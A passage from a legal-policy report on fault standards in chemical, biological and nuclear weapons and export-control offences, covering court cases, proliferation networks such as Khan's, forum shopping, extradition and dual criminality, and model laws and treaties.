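In 2015 another British court sentenced Mohammed Ali to eight years for attempting to possess a chemical weapon, after he had tried to buy ricin. The Independent reported that the judge said the case called for a deterrent sentence. Both offences carried a maximum of life, so Ali's sentence was probably longer than Patel's three years more because of Patel's mitigation than because the two were charged under different Acts.

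Terrorist plans bring heavier sentences. In the Cologne ricin case, a German court sentenced a man in 2020 to ten years for producing ricin as a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of violence. His partner received eight years, according to *National Enforcement of Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, a chapter of an online course. The charge was intentional production. None of the German cases described here relied on the negligence offence that the two chambers of parliament had argued over in 1990.

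In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a knowledge standard did not prevent federal prosecutors from applying a weapons law to a minor poisoning. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months, she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door handle. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

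Bond knew what the chemicals were and wanted to hurt her friend, so she met the fault standard and would have met any higher one. The US Supreme Court reversed her conviction by narrowing the definition. Six of the nine justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover a purely local crime of the kind states normally prosecute. The other three thought that the statute plainly covered her conduct but that Congress had no power to punish it.

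### A strict liability charge that failed

Singapore's High Court also narrowed the prohibited act in a case where the fault standard favoured the prosecution. In July 2013 Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore shipping agent, paid US$72,016.76 for a North Korean ship to return from Cuba through the Panama Canal. Panamanian authorities stopped the ship and found missile systems, two fighter aircraft and ammunition under 10,500 tonnes of sugar. Prosecutors charged Chinpo under regulations prohibiting the transfer of assets that "may reasonably be used to contribute" to North Korea's nuclear, missile and other weapons of mass destruction programmes.

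The trial judge applied strict liability to the payment's possible use, convicted Chinpo and fined it S$80,000. Chinpo could have avoided conviction by proving that it had made an honest mistake despite taking due care.

In *Chinpo Shipping Co (Pte) Ltd v Public Prosecutor* (2017), the High Court of Singapore judges hearing the appeal agreed on both the standard and the lack of care. If fault had been the only issue, Chinpo should have lost. It had made no inquiries about the payment. In about four years, it had sent 605 payments worth more than US$40 million for North Korean clients, and it had left ships' names off the bank's forms.

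The judges quashed the conviction because they limited the offence to transfers that could buy assets with a direct role in developing nuclear weapons. A canal fee was not such a transfer, and the cargo was conventional weaponry. They also interpreted "may reasonably be used" to mean that a reasonable person with Chinpo's knowledge would have realised what the payment could contribute to. This added something close to a negligence test to an offence they had just called strict.

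The judges said strict liability placed a "very onerous burden" on an accused who could not know its limits. Even if Chinpo had asked for the cargo list, it would have learned only about the sugar. Their concern may explain why they interpreted the prohibited act so narrowly.

One Free Korea's *What the Chinpo Decision doesn’t mean for the U.N.’s North Korea sanctions* (2017) argues that the appeal decision is not a persuasive precedent for interpreting UN sanctions narrowly. But the prosecution's evidence was thin. Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinpo Shipping Case Implodes* points out that the trial judge had relied on a single expert witness to link the missiles to the nuclear programme. Chinpo's conviction for sending money abroad without a licence survived the appeal. That charge required no link to weapons, and the trial court had fined the company more for it (S$100,000).

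### When prosecutors use a lesser charge

Prosecutors tend to fall back on licensing, smuggling or forgery charges when they cannot prove what the accused knew about the goods. In 1998 a Swedish student sent his cousin in Tehran a thyratron, an electrical switch that can trigger a nuclear weapon but also has medical uses. He said he thought it was for civilian use. Bauer and Wetter report that prosecutors had little evidence of what he knew and so charged him with smuggling and with forging the end-user certificate. He received four months in prison.

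Prosecutors in the Belgian isopropanol case also did not have to prove anything about weapons. Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian companies sent 168 tonnes of isopropanol, an industrial solvent that can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, to Syria without licences. One of them, the chemical wholesaler AAE Chemie, argued in court that the customs service's online tool had not mentioned the licence requirement. The court in Antwerp convicted all three companies and two directors in 2019, although the customs authority had no indication that anyone had made sarin from the shipments. AAE Chemie's argument, if true, would have defeated a criminal charge under the US willfulness standard.

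Most of the Belgian fines were conditional. AAE Chemie had to pay only €50,000 of its €346,443 fine, and the other two companies owed €100,000 and €50,000. The directors received prison sentences of four and twelve months. AAE Chemie declared bankruptcy before the verdict, and its lawyer blamed the bankruptcy on the case, so the prosecution may have cost the company more than the sentence did.

A lesser charge can still bring a long sentence. After British police arrested a group in London in 2003 over a suspected ricin plot, prosecutors charged several men under the Chemical Weapons Act and terrorism law. The jury acquitted one of the main suspects of conspiring to carry out a chemical attack but convicted him of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, and he received 17 years in prison. Public nuisance was then a common-law offence with no fixed maximum sentence,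 whereas the fine in Castle's case was for an offence that did not allow prison.

Convictions for the serious export offence often bring sentences far below the maximum. A man who sent aircraft parts from the UK to Iran received a suspended sentence of 18 months in 2005. Alexander George sent fighter aircraft parts there between 2010 and 2016, kept trading after customs officers questioned him twice, and made an estimated profit of more than £5 million. He was sentenced to two and a half years. In the Euroturbine case, Dutch prosecutors asked for up to three years, but the director had to serve only one month. The choice between a serious and a minor offence can therefore matter less at sentencing than the statutory maximums suggest.

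### How much the cases can show

A 2009 report by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that most EU states had conducted few or no prosecutions over dual-use exports, despite having large industries making or trading these goods. Even Germany, the EU's largest exporter, has fewer than a hundred criminal proceedings over export controls in a typical year, according to Bauer and Bromley. In an earlier European Commission survey cited by Bauer and Wetter, two-thirds of member states treated even unintentional breaches as crimes, but fewer than half of all member states had ever applied their criminal penalties. A low fault standard therefore did not reliably lead to prosecutions.

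King's College London (2015) warns against judging a control system by the number of its prosecutions. Few prosecutions may mean that exporters comply, that officials miss offences, or that officials handle them in other ways. B4Ukraine's *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia* reports that by April 2024 there had been more than 250 UK investigations of sanctions breaches, but only six fines over trade with Russia and no prosecutions. These cases show how rarely an investigation reaches court, although they did not involve weapons offences.

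The cases that reach a court are also unrepresentative. Foreign intelligence led investigators to Truppel and Slebos, and an American tip led them to Patel. Officials are more likely to notice people who deal with a buyer already being watched, and prosecutors prefer cases in which lies or hidden shipments prove knowledge. Exporters who were merely careless more often pay a settlement, receive a warning letter or escape notice. The reported cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a negligence offence makes ordinary exporters more careful.

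Published accounts also differ on some prison sentences. Bauer and Wetter report that Slebos's 2005 conviction brought a one-year term, reduced to four months. Bauer reports twelve months with six suspended, raised on appeal in 2009 to eighteen months with eight suspended. Bauer and Bromley describe Mayer's three-year sentence as suspended, although German courts can suspend only sentences of two years or less.

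Differences in the rules of evidence make it harder still to isolate the effect of the fault standard. German prosecutors can use intercepted telephone calls to show what an exporter knew, while British courts generally do not admit them. The same knowledge standard is therefore harder to meet in Britain than in Germany when the best evidence is an intercepted call.

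## Whether different fault standards invite forum shopping

Because Austria's main weapons offence does not cover carelessness, a supplier who asks few questions might prefer to work there rather than in Germany or Switzerland. Lawyers call it forum shopping when someone chooses a country because its law is more favourable. Prosecutors can do it too, by bringing a case in the country where it is easiest to win.

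The worry about forum shopping combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders choose countries by their fault standards | Messages, testimony or legal advice comparing the standards; work that moves when a country changes only its standard | Offenders staying in a country with a strict standard when they could have left |
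| Offenders choose countries by other weaknesses | Signs that they knew of a missing law, a licensing gap or poor inspections, and used it | Offenders working mainly in well-policed countries |
| Prosecutors choose countries by their fault standards | Several states able to try the same person, and a decision to use the one with the lowest standard | Each state trying whomever it can arrest |

Offenders rarely explain why they chose a country, so most of the evidence is indirect. According to Bauer, the usual assumption is that people who supply weapons programmes seek out weak states, but this is "difficult to prove". She says they also use the countries with the best ports, airports and export agencies. A shipment through a busy port with few controls fits both explanations.

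There is also reason to doubt that fault standards attract many offenders. Deliberate suppliers, who make up most of those taken to court, are guilty under almost any standard. Careless suppliers don't realise they are committing an offence, so they have no reason to look for a country with a more lenient standard. The people who could gain are traders who suspect a buyer, would rather not find out more, and know enough law to see that ignorance protects them better in some countries than in others.

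### Where the Khan network worked

The best-documented case concerns nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Dutch uranium enrichment industry in the early 1970s and apparently took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan. He ran an enrichment programme there, and his network of engineers and businessmen later sold the technology to Iran and Libya. The Dispatch (2021) lists the network's main locations outside Pakistan as Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland, Turkey and Dubai in the United Arab Emirates.

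| Place | What the network did there | The law at the time | Likely attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Received goods and sent them on to Iran and Libya | No general export control law until 2007 | Missing offence; busy port |
| Malaysia | Had a factory make centrifuge parts | The nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts; a general export control law followed in 2010 | Missing offence; capable industry; family ties |
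| South Africa | Had engineering firms make piping and other equipment | Export and nuclear licensing offences | Capable industry; weak enforcement |
| Switzerland | Obtained valves, machines and expertise | A weapons offence that covered even negligent help | Skills and old contacts |
| Turkey | Had centrifuge motors and frequency converters assembled from European parts | Turkey belonged to the Zangger Committee, a group of states that agree on which nuclear exports to control | Skills and old contacts |

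Dubai and Malaysia had hardly any offence to which a fault standard could apply, so the network didn't need a lenient one. According to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), had about 30 permanent staff. It made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003 investigators in Italy found aluminium parts in SCOPE's wooden boxes on a ship bound for Libya.

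The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not control such parts. The affair had embarrassed the government, which gave the police an incentive to say so, but *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) also treats Malaysia as having had no non-proliferation law to apply.

Even if Malaysia had had an export offence, the fault standard would probably not have mattered for the main participants. According to the police, BSA Tahir, the Sri Lankan businessman who placed the order, and Urs Tinner, the Swiss engineer who supervised production, both knew where the parts were going, so both would have met a standard of intent. SCOPE's managers are a harder case. Tinner took back his drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the company's computer, saying he was protecting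 trade secrets. A negligence offence might have covered managers who accepted this explanation. But Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not tell from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, so a court might well have excused an engineering firm for not realising it.

Tahir first planned to make the parts in Turkey but changed his mind in 2001. The police give no reason. Malaysia had fewer controls, which may have appealed to him, but he had also married a Malaysian in 1998 and become a permanent resident. *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury 2018) argues that personal connections and a country's level of development often matter as much as lax regulation. All three were present in Malaysia, so we cannot tell from this case which of them determined his choice.

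South Africa did have the necessary offences. In September 2004 the authorities seized eleven containers of centrifuge equipment. They charged Gerhard Wisser, a German national, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss national, under the Nuclear Energy Act, which requires a licence to possess such equipment. They also charged both men under the non-proliferation law over a machine tool that had reached Libya through Dubai. Both later pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences.

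Blackford says the network clearly targeted South Africa for its skilled firms and weak controls. The controls were certainly weak, since the authorities apparently learned of the factory only from foreign investigators. The evidence that the network chose the country for these reasons is weaker. It consists largely of the fact that the network operated there and of comments about good infrastructure and overstretched police that an analyst made to a news agency in response to a different case.

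Switzerland is the strongest evidence that the network did not choose where to operate based on fault standards. From 1998, the Swiss War Material Act punished even negligent help with nuclear weapons, and it covered residents who acted abroad. Urs Tinner's father, Friedrich, still ran a Swiss company while allegedly arranging supplies for Libya, and a Swiss company owned by Urs's brother Marco helped equip the Malaysian factory. They presumably stayed because their homes, businesses and suppliers were there. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted all three men under the Act.

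Turkey's law is weaker evidence for or against forum shopping. As a member of the Zangger Committee, Turkey had agreed to control listed nuclear equipment, but the committee has no common rule on what an exporter must have known. The two Turkish engineers whom the Malaysian police named had useful backgrounds. One had worked for Siemens, and the other had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s.

Some early suppliers did not need to move abroad because their own country's law had a gap. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) reports that two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes for Pakistan's centrifuges. The Dutch authorities had asked the companies not to, but had no export ban to invoke.

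The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes the network's central figures as well-off businessmen who exploited gaps in export laws and the ambiguity of dual-use technology. That ambiguity makes it hard to prove that a trafficker knew a part was meant for a weapon, since the part might also fit a water pump. But the difficulty exists in every country, so a trafficker can benefit from it without moving to another one.

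### Other cases of choosing a country

The case of Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, is a clearer example of shopping. He wanted to buy triggered spark gaps, electrical switches that can help detonate a nuclear weapon, for a customer in Pakistan. According to Blackford, a French firm allegedly told him that he would need an export licence for Pakistan. He then went to an American company and named the destination as South Africa, where exports required no licence.

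Karni was looking for a licensing rule he could satisfy by lying. He might have preferred the American requirement of willfulness if he had been comparing fault standards, but his lie made willfulness easy to prove. He pleaded guilty, and an American court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2005.

A British trader used two other countries in a similar way. Bauer reports that he was waiting for official advice on exporting gyrocompasses to Azerbaijan. Gyrocompasses can be used in missiles, but moving them within the EU required no licence, so he sent several to a company in Malta, which tried to export them to Iran. A customs officer who had just been trained in dual-use goods became suspicious and stopped them. The trader took the goods back and sent two to Iran through Norway. In 2008 a British court sentenced him to 18 months in prison and confiscated £432,970. Norway fined the shipping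 agent there one million crowns. The trader relied on free movement within the EU and then on a false transit declaration, not on the fault standards of Malta or Norway.

Larger counts do not show a preference for lenient fault standards either. Salisbury cites a 2015 study by Ian Stewart and Nick Gillard of 122 cases of illicit Iranian procurement. China appeared in 38 of them, the United Arab Emirates in 13, the US in six, Austria in five and Spain in four. Malaysia appeared in three, plus two that also involved Singapore. China's main weapons offence requires intent, as Austria's does, but the size of Chinese industry explains China's high count at least as well. The figures include only discovered cases, so they probably undercount cases in the countries with the weakest enforcement.

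NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers that Malaysia was an ideal choice for Iranian buyers because it had almost no controls on trans-shipment. This too was a gap in what the law prohibited, and no fault standard could have filled it.

Bauer and Bromley warn that offenders may exploit the most lenient legal system in the EU, but they are referring to penalties. They cite a European Commission survey in which maximum prison terms for export violations range from 30 years in France to three in Cyprus, with none in Slovakia. They also report that EU states differ in how aware an offender must be of breaking the law, and they caution against overemphasising national differences.

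Traffickers would also find it hard to choose a country by its fault standard. The same account describes German export law as imposing strict liability, although the German statute grades its penalties by fault. If specialists can disagree about one of the best-known laws in Europe, few traffickers are likely to have ranked countries this way.

### Where prosecutors bring their cases

There is little evidence that prosecutors choose where to bring a case based on the fault standard. In the gyrocompass case, Britain tried the trader and Norway fined the Norwegian shipping agent. In the Khan cases, South Africa tried Wisser and Geiges, although Switzerland could probably have prosecuted Geiges as a Swiss national under a law that punishes negligence. Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by early 2007. Pakistan, where the network began, had questioned around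 twenty people but prosecuted none.

Prosecutors in Europe sometimes have to agree on which country should take a case. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps them decide, publishes guidelines that give most weight to the locations of the crime, suspect, witnesses and evidence. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should not choose a country merely to avoid legal requirements that apply elsewhere, which would include a demanding fault standard. These discussions are confidential, so the fault standard may influence the choice more than public records show.

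Choosing between offences within one country is much more common. The South African prosecutors did this when they charged unlicensed possession of the centrifuge equipment, which did not require proof that the equipment had left or was about to leave the country.

### Laws that follow the offender

Moving to a lenient country often doesn't help an offender, because the laws of stricter countries still apply. All 36 states that Gibson and Shirazyan studied closely claimed jurisdiction over their own nationals abroad, and the vast majority also covered residents. A few, including Austria, cover a person who becomes a citizen after committing the crime. Swiss law, for example, still applied to Urs Tinner when he went to work in Malaysia.

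Coverage is less complete worldwide. Of the 51 states that reported any laws that apply abroad, 44 had them for biological weapons and 43 for nuclear weapons. The survey could not include China or Malaysia because the 1540 Committee had not completed matrices for them. Nationality rules also do little about an offender whose own country has no relevant law and who can settle in another country without one.

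American law reaches further, because it still applies to American goods after they leave the US. David Levick, an Australian indicted on charges of buying American equipment for Iran, had still not been extradited years later, when Salisbury's article appeared in August 2018. Australia extradited him that December, and an American court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2019. The US also uses trade agreements to extend its controls. Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector* reports that Malaysia has signed one that commits it to mirror American export controls.

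An offender may also face trial in more than one country. International law has no settled rule on which state prosecutes first. Gibson and Shirazyan describe several approaches, which give priority to the state where the crime took place, the state bringing the most serious charge, or the state that started proceedings first. A verdict in one country generally does not prevent a trial in another, so a mild sentence in a lenient country may offer little protection to an offender who later travels.

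Europe's Schengen area is an exception. A final judgment in one Schengen state generally bars a second trial for the same acts in the others, even if their laws classify the acts differently. An acquittal in a state that punishes only intent could therefore block a prosecution for negligence elsewhere, though the accused usually has little control over which state acts first.

Someone who operates from a country without a suitable offence may still be detained there. Malaysia detained Tahir under a security law that allowed it to hold people indefinitely without charge or trial, and released him after four years, according to Dawn.

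### How dual criminality works

A state that claims jurisdiction over someone abroad usually needs another state to extradite them. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* points out that the two weapons conventions and Resolution 1540 contain no rules on extradition. Ordinary extradition law therefore applies, and it normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both states (dual criminality).

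Suppose that the trader sold thiodiglycol from Zurich and then moved to Vienna, and Switzerland wants her back. The details vary between countries, but the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Switzerland sends a request that describes what she did and the offence it has charged.
2. The Austrian court imagines that she did the same things in Austria. It adapts the facts where necessary, for example by treating a missing Swiss licence as a missing Austrian one.
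3. It asks whether that conduct would be a crime under Austrian law, whatever the crime is called.
4. It checks that the crime is serious enough. Under the European Convention on Extradition of 1957, it must carry a maximum of at least one year in prison in both states.
5. It considers other obstacles, such as her nationality or an earlier trial. In many countries a minister then makes the final decision.

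The third step depends on whether the court compares conduct or definitions. If it compared definitions element by element, small differences in drafting would defeat many requests. In *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), the House of Lords held that UK courts should instead ask whether the conduct described in the request would be criminal in England. The US had sought the extradition of Ian Norris, a retired British executive, on charges of price-fixing and obstructing justice. Norris still won on the main charge, because price-fixing alone had not been a crime in England at the relevant time. Britain eventually extradited him on the obstruction charges.

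A Canadian extradition case shows how far a court may take foreign law into account. The US accused Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, of deceiving a bank about Huawei's business in Iran and so putting the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. Her lawyers argued that the alleged lie could not have harmed a bank in Canada, which no longer had similar sanctions. In May 2020 the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled against her. It held that the essence of her alleged conduct was fraud, and that it could consider the American sanctions to understand why the alleged lie mattered to the bank. She reached an agreement with American prosecutors in 2021, so she was never extradited.

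Article 43(2) of the UN Convention against Corruption uses the conduct test. States must treat dual criminality as satisfied if the underlying conduct is a crime in both the requesting and the requested state, even if they name or classify the crime differently. The article applies only to cooperation under that convention, but it would be easy to copy into another agreement. It leaves open whether "conduct" includes the accused's mental state.

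An extradition request can still fail a conduct test when one state controls goods that the other does not. American prosecutors accused Majid Kakavand, an Iranian, of buying American electronics for Iran through a company in Malaysia. French police arrested him in 2009, but a Paris court refused to extradite him in 2010, reportedly because the exports would not have broken French law. Here, too, the laws differed in what they prohibited rather than in the mental state they required.

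### A negligence charge in a country that punishes only intent

Now suppose that the trader's only mistake was skipping a routine check on her buyer. Switzerland charges her with negligence, which carries a maximum of one year in prison and so just meets the threshold in the 1957 convention. If she had made the same mistake in Vienna, no Austrian weapons offence would cover it. The Austrian court should therefore refuse to extradite her unless another Austrian law, perhaps on exports, makes her carelessness a crime with a sufficient penalty.

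The answer may change if the extradition request includes the fact that she had read about the buyer's links to an army laboratory. The Austrian court might then find conditional intent and allow the extradition. But after she arrived, the Swiss court could still convict her of negligence without deciding whether she had accepted the danger, so her conviction would rest on a different mental state from her extradition.

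In *Assange v Swedish Prosecution Authority* (2011), a case about alleged sexual offences, English judges held that the facts in an extradition request must compel, not merely allow, the inference that the accused had the mental state English law requires. Otherwise, the accused could be convicted abroad of something that is not a crime in England. Under this test, a request based on negligence would usually fail if the matching English offence required knowledge.

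Other countries are less demanding. In *Canada (Justice) v Fischbacher* (2009), the US sought a man's extradition for first-degree murder, which requires premeditation. The Canadian judge had found enough evidence only for second-degree murder, but the Supreme Court of Canada allowed the government to surrender him on the more serious charge. The alleged conduct was a crime in Canada either way, so the difference in the mental element did not matter. Under the Swiss statute on international assistance, courts must disregard the "special forms of fault" in Swiss law when they assess dual criminality for extradition. This probably covers requirements such as a particular motive. It is less certain whether it would let a negligence charge match an offence that requires ordinary intent.

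Courts therefore have no uniform rule, but the cases suggest that a difference in the grade or label of an offence should not prevent extradition if the requested state has some offence that covers the alleged conduct and state of mind. The requested state will probably refuse if the alleged facts would not amount to any offence under its own law. A state that punishes negligence can thus cooperate with almost every requesting state, while one that punishes only intent may have to refuse some requests.

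The penalty threshold blocks many of these extradition requests before anyone considers the mental element. Breaches punishable only by a fine, such as negligent dual-use exports from Germany and no-fault exports from the UK, could not normally support extradition, even if both states had the same rule.

The EU has partly removed the problem between its own members. Under the European arrest warrant, a state must surrender a suspect without checking dual criminality if the offence falls into one of 32 listed categories and carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the state that issued the warrant. One category is illicit trafficking in weapons, and Germany's negligent chemical weapons offence carries a maximum of exactly three years, so a German court could probably use the list to have a careless supplier surrendered from Austria. Austria could still refuse if the supplier had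 acted at least partly in Austria. Switzerland is outside the system, so its requests cannot rely on the list.

### Sharing evidence

A state that refuses to extradite a suspect may still share evidence. Extradition restricts a person's liberty in a way that sharing a company register does not, and many states apply a looser test to legal assistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", but lets them decide what is appropriate.

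Article 46(9) of the Convention against Corruption is again more precise. It lets a state refuse assistance for lack of dual criminality but, where the state's legal system allows, requires it to provide help that involves no coercion. Austria might therefore hand over public records or interview a willing witness in the trader's case, but refuse to search her office. European states commonly draw a similar line between coercive measures and other kinds of help.

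Switzerland orders a search or another coercive measure for a foreign state only if the alleged facts show the objective elements of a Swiss offence, meaning outward facts such as the sale and the chemical. A missing mental element does not block the request, so a state could obtain bank records from Switzerland for a negligence case even if the matching Swiss offence required intent.

Evidence often does not arrive, for reasons unrelated to fault. Bauer considers it virtually impossible to obtain evidence from the country suspected of building the weapon. Breivik and Toft found that cooperation over the Khan network was imperfect, possibly because some states wanted to protect their intelligence sources.

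### How much of the risk comes from fault standards

Fault standards explain very little of the known forum shopping. The Khan network and the Iranian buyers used places that lacked the relevant offences, had poor inspections, or offered good ports or trusted partners. Harmonising the mental element without closing those gaps would have stopped almost none of their trade. The evidence is incomplete because traffickers keep few records of their reasons, but Switzerland's place in the Khan network is hard to explain if its members prioritised a lenient standard.

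Fault standards matter more when a state seeks extradition than when a supplier chooses where to operate. A careless supplier in a country that punishes only intent may be safe from extradition without having chosen that country for its law. Many states also refuse to extradite their own nationals and offer to try them at home instead, where the local standard may lead to an acquittal. This probably affects few people, because negligence prosecutions for weapons offences are rare.

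These cases mostly involve smugglers, who expected to hide what they were doing. But a large company that operates openly, such as an AI developer deciding where to train a model, has lawyers who can compare fault standards in advance, and executives who may care a great deal whether an honest mistake could send them to prison. The proliferation record contains almost no evidence on how such a company would choose.

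## How fault standards have been harmonised elsewhere

Governments, international organisations and academics have tried to bring national fault standards closer together in four ways: publishing model laws, writing mental states into treaties, setting a common minimum in EU law, and relying on an international court to interpret a shared text. The methods differ most in the consequences for a state that departs from the common standard.

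| Method | Does it bind states? | What happens to a state that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Model law | No | Nothing |
| Treaty that names a mental state | Yes, if they join | Other members can complain, and some extraditions may fail |
| EU directive | Yes, with few exceptions | The European Commission can take it to court, which can impose fines |
| Court ruling on a shared text | Yes, where that text applies | Its own courts must follow the ruling anyway |

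### Model laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not specify a fault standard, and neither do the sample clauses that the OPCW's legal staff drafted for national laws. In the OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), almost every offence begins "Any person [level of intent]", and the drafter has to fill in the bracket. A footnote gives the examples "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence". It does not mention simple negligence or strict liability, but the kit does not rule them out. A shorter version, published under the same title in 2014, keeps the bracket but drops the examples.

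The bracket at least shows drafters that they have to decide on a fault standard, which the OPCW's 1996 model prohibition did not. But it encourages them to choose one adverb for a whole sentence, and courts must then work out which elements of the offence the adverb applies to.

The 2010 kit also suggests a duty that would avoid some of these difficulties. Traders would have to tell the national authority if they doubted that a buyer wanted a chemical for permitted purposes, for example because the order was larger than the buyer could plausibly use. A trader who suspected her thiodiglycol buyer and kept quiet could then be guilty of failing to report him, and the prosecutor would not have to show that she had accepted the prospect of mustard gas. The duty would not apply to a trader who noticed nothing suspicious.

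Barry Kellman, a law professor, and Edward Tanzman of Argonne National Laboratory wrote a complete prototype statute in 1998. In *Use of the Web Edition of the Manual for National Implementation* (2000), they explain that the project arose from concern that each country would implement the convention without regard to the others. They assembled the prototype from clauses in existing national laws. When several countries had similar clauses, they picked the wording that was simplest, most universal and most consistent with the rest.

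| Clause in the prototype | Source | Fault words |
|---|---|---|
| Using chemical weapons or helping to produce them | Malta | None |
| Concealing information about chemical weapons | Malta | "Knowingly" |
| Making a false statement to an inspector | Australia | "Intentionally or recklessly" |
| Hampering an inspection | Italy | None |
| Disclosing confidential information | Canada | "Knowingly" |
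| Liability of company officers for the company's offence | UK | "Any neglect" |

Oddly, the prototype specifies the mental state for lying to an inspector but not for using a chemical weapon. The clauses made more sense in their original countries, where a default rule supplied the missing mental state. In Italy, for example, a serious crime requires intent unless the law expressly provides otherwise. A country that copies the Italian clause doesn't acquire that default rule. Tanzman and Kellman did warn users to check the text against their own constitution and laws.

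The section of Australia's biological weapons act that makes it unlawful to develop or keep biological weapons mentions no mental state (Federal Register of Legislation, 2015). A note in the act refers readers to the Criminal Code, which supplies one. A country without such a code that copied the section would therefore copy the offence without its mental-state requirement.

There is little evidence that many states copied the fault wording of any model law. VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft treaty legislation, has published a sample act on biological weapons, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists a newer VERTIC model law from March 2023. Botswana probably used the sample act, because the clauses in its own act on tampering with and diverting biological agents closely match VERTIC's. The Botswana act, in Botswana Laws' *Biological and Toxin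 Weapons (Prohibition)*, defines the use of a weapon as "intentionally" releasing an agent.

Ireland grades fault by the type of act, an approach not found in any of the OPCW's sample clauses. Under the Law Reform Commission's *Biological Weapons Act 2011* (2011), a person who develops, produces or uses a biological agent for a hostile purpose commits an offence only if they do so "knowingly". For someone who acquires, possesses or transfers an agent, recklessness about the hostile purpose is enough. The distinction is sensible because a person who makes an agent for a hostile purpose can hardly be unaware of that purpose, while a courier or storekeeper may only suspect it.

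Many states have passed biological weapons laws since Resolution 1540, so model laws had a good opportunity to shape them. De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, found a clear increase in such legislation over 18 years, but also found that general biological weapons laws diverge from those aimed at terrorism. Model laws may have saved drafters some work, but they did not lead states to a common text.

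### Treaties that name a mental state

The Nuclear Terrorism Convention of 2005 requires its members to punish anyone who "unlawfully and intentionally" possesses radioactive material or makes a nuclear device, if that person also intends to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. The offence therefore has two mental elements. A scrap dealer who knowingly keeps a stolen radioactive source to sell the metal meets only the first, so the convention does not cover the dealer's conduct.

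The convention sets a slightly lower fault standard for people who help a group. Their contribution must be intentional, but they need not share the group's aim if they know that the group intends to commit the offence. This rule came from the Terrorist Bombing Convention of the 1990s, and the *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* reproduces that convention's wording. The rule would cover a mechanic who repairs a group's van only for the money but knows about the planned attack.

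A protocol on unlawful acts at sea, also from 2005, is closer to the trader's situation because it covers the transport of weapons and their components by ship. The carrier must again act "unlawfully and intentionally", and the protocol adds a mental element that depends on the cargo.

| Cargo | Further mental element |
|---|---|
| Explosives or radioactive material | Knowledge that someone intends to use it to cause death, injury or damage, or to threaten this, in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government |
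| A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Knowledge that it is such a weapon |
| Nuclear material or specialised nuclear equipment | Knowledge that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear activity outside international safeguards |
| Other equipment, materials, software or technology that would contribute significantly to such a weapon | Intention that it will be used for that purpose |

The standard in the last row is the most demanding, and it covers the most ordinary goods. A ship may carry thousands of containers of pumps, chemicals and electronics, and a lower standard could have exposed crews and shipping companies to prosecution over cargo that looked normal. But under the higher standard, a trader who knows about the weapons workshop and cares only about her fee may escape conviction in a country that requires her to want the result, though she would be guilty in one that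 treats certainty about a result as intent.

Neither treaty defines "intentionally", so a German court would normally treat conditional intent as enough and an English court probably would not. Members may also punish less culpable conduct than the treaties require. None of the prosecutions described earlier relied on either treaty, so they do not show whether the common wording made any difference.

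The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), handles the problem better because it includes a default rule with definitions. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if she acts with "intent and knowledge", unless the statute provides otherwise. The article defines intent separately for each kind of element:

- For conduct, she must mean to engage in it.
- For a consequence, she must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.
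- For a circumstance, she must be aware that it exists, which the article calls knowledge.

The statute uses the exception for military commanders, who can be guilty if they "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes. It thus contains both the general standard and the departures from it in one document, much as the German Criminal Code does. But Article 30 governs trials at the ICC and does not oblige states to adopt the same rule for their own weapons offences.

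### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The most direct attempt to set one standard for chemical and biological weapons offences was a draft treaty that never became law. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project, began work in 1996 on the treaty, which would have made these offences international crimes, and discussed drafts with lawyers and officials at Harvard in 1997 and Cambridge in 1998. The drafters were worried about inconsistent national laws, and their *Commentary* argues that Resolution 1540 could make the inconsistency worse, because it requires every state to legislate without defining a common offence.

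Article I of the draft applies to anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, acquires, keeps, transfers or uses the weapons. Under the draft, any member state could arrest and extradite a supplier who knowingly gave substantial help to another country's weapons programme. The German and Swiss negligence offences go well beyond the draft, which would not cover a supplier who was merely careless.

Article II gives the accused a defence if she "reasonably believed" that the convention did not prohibit her conduct. According to the *Commentary*, the aim was to avoid punishing people unfairly, and the drafters were more concerned with those in authority than with unwitting subordinates. A superior's order alone does not make a belief reasonable.

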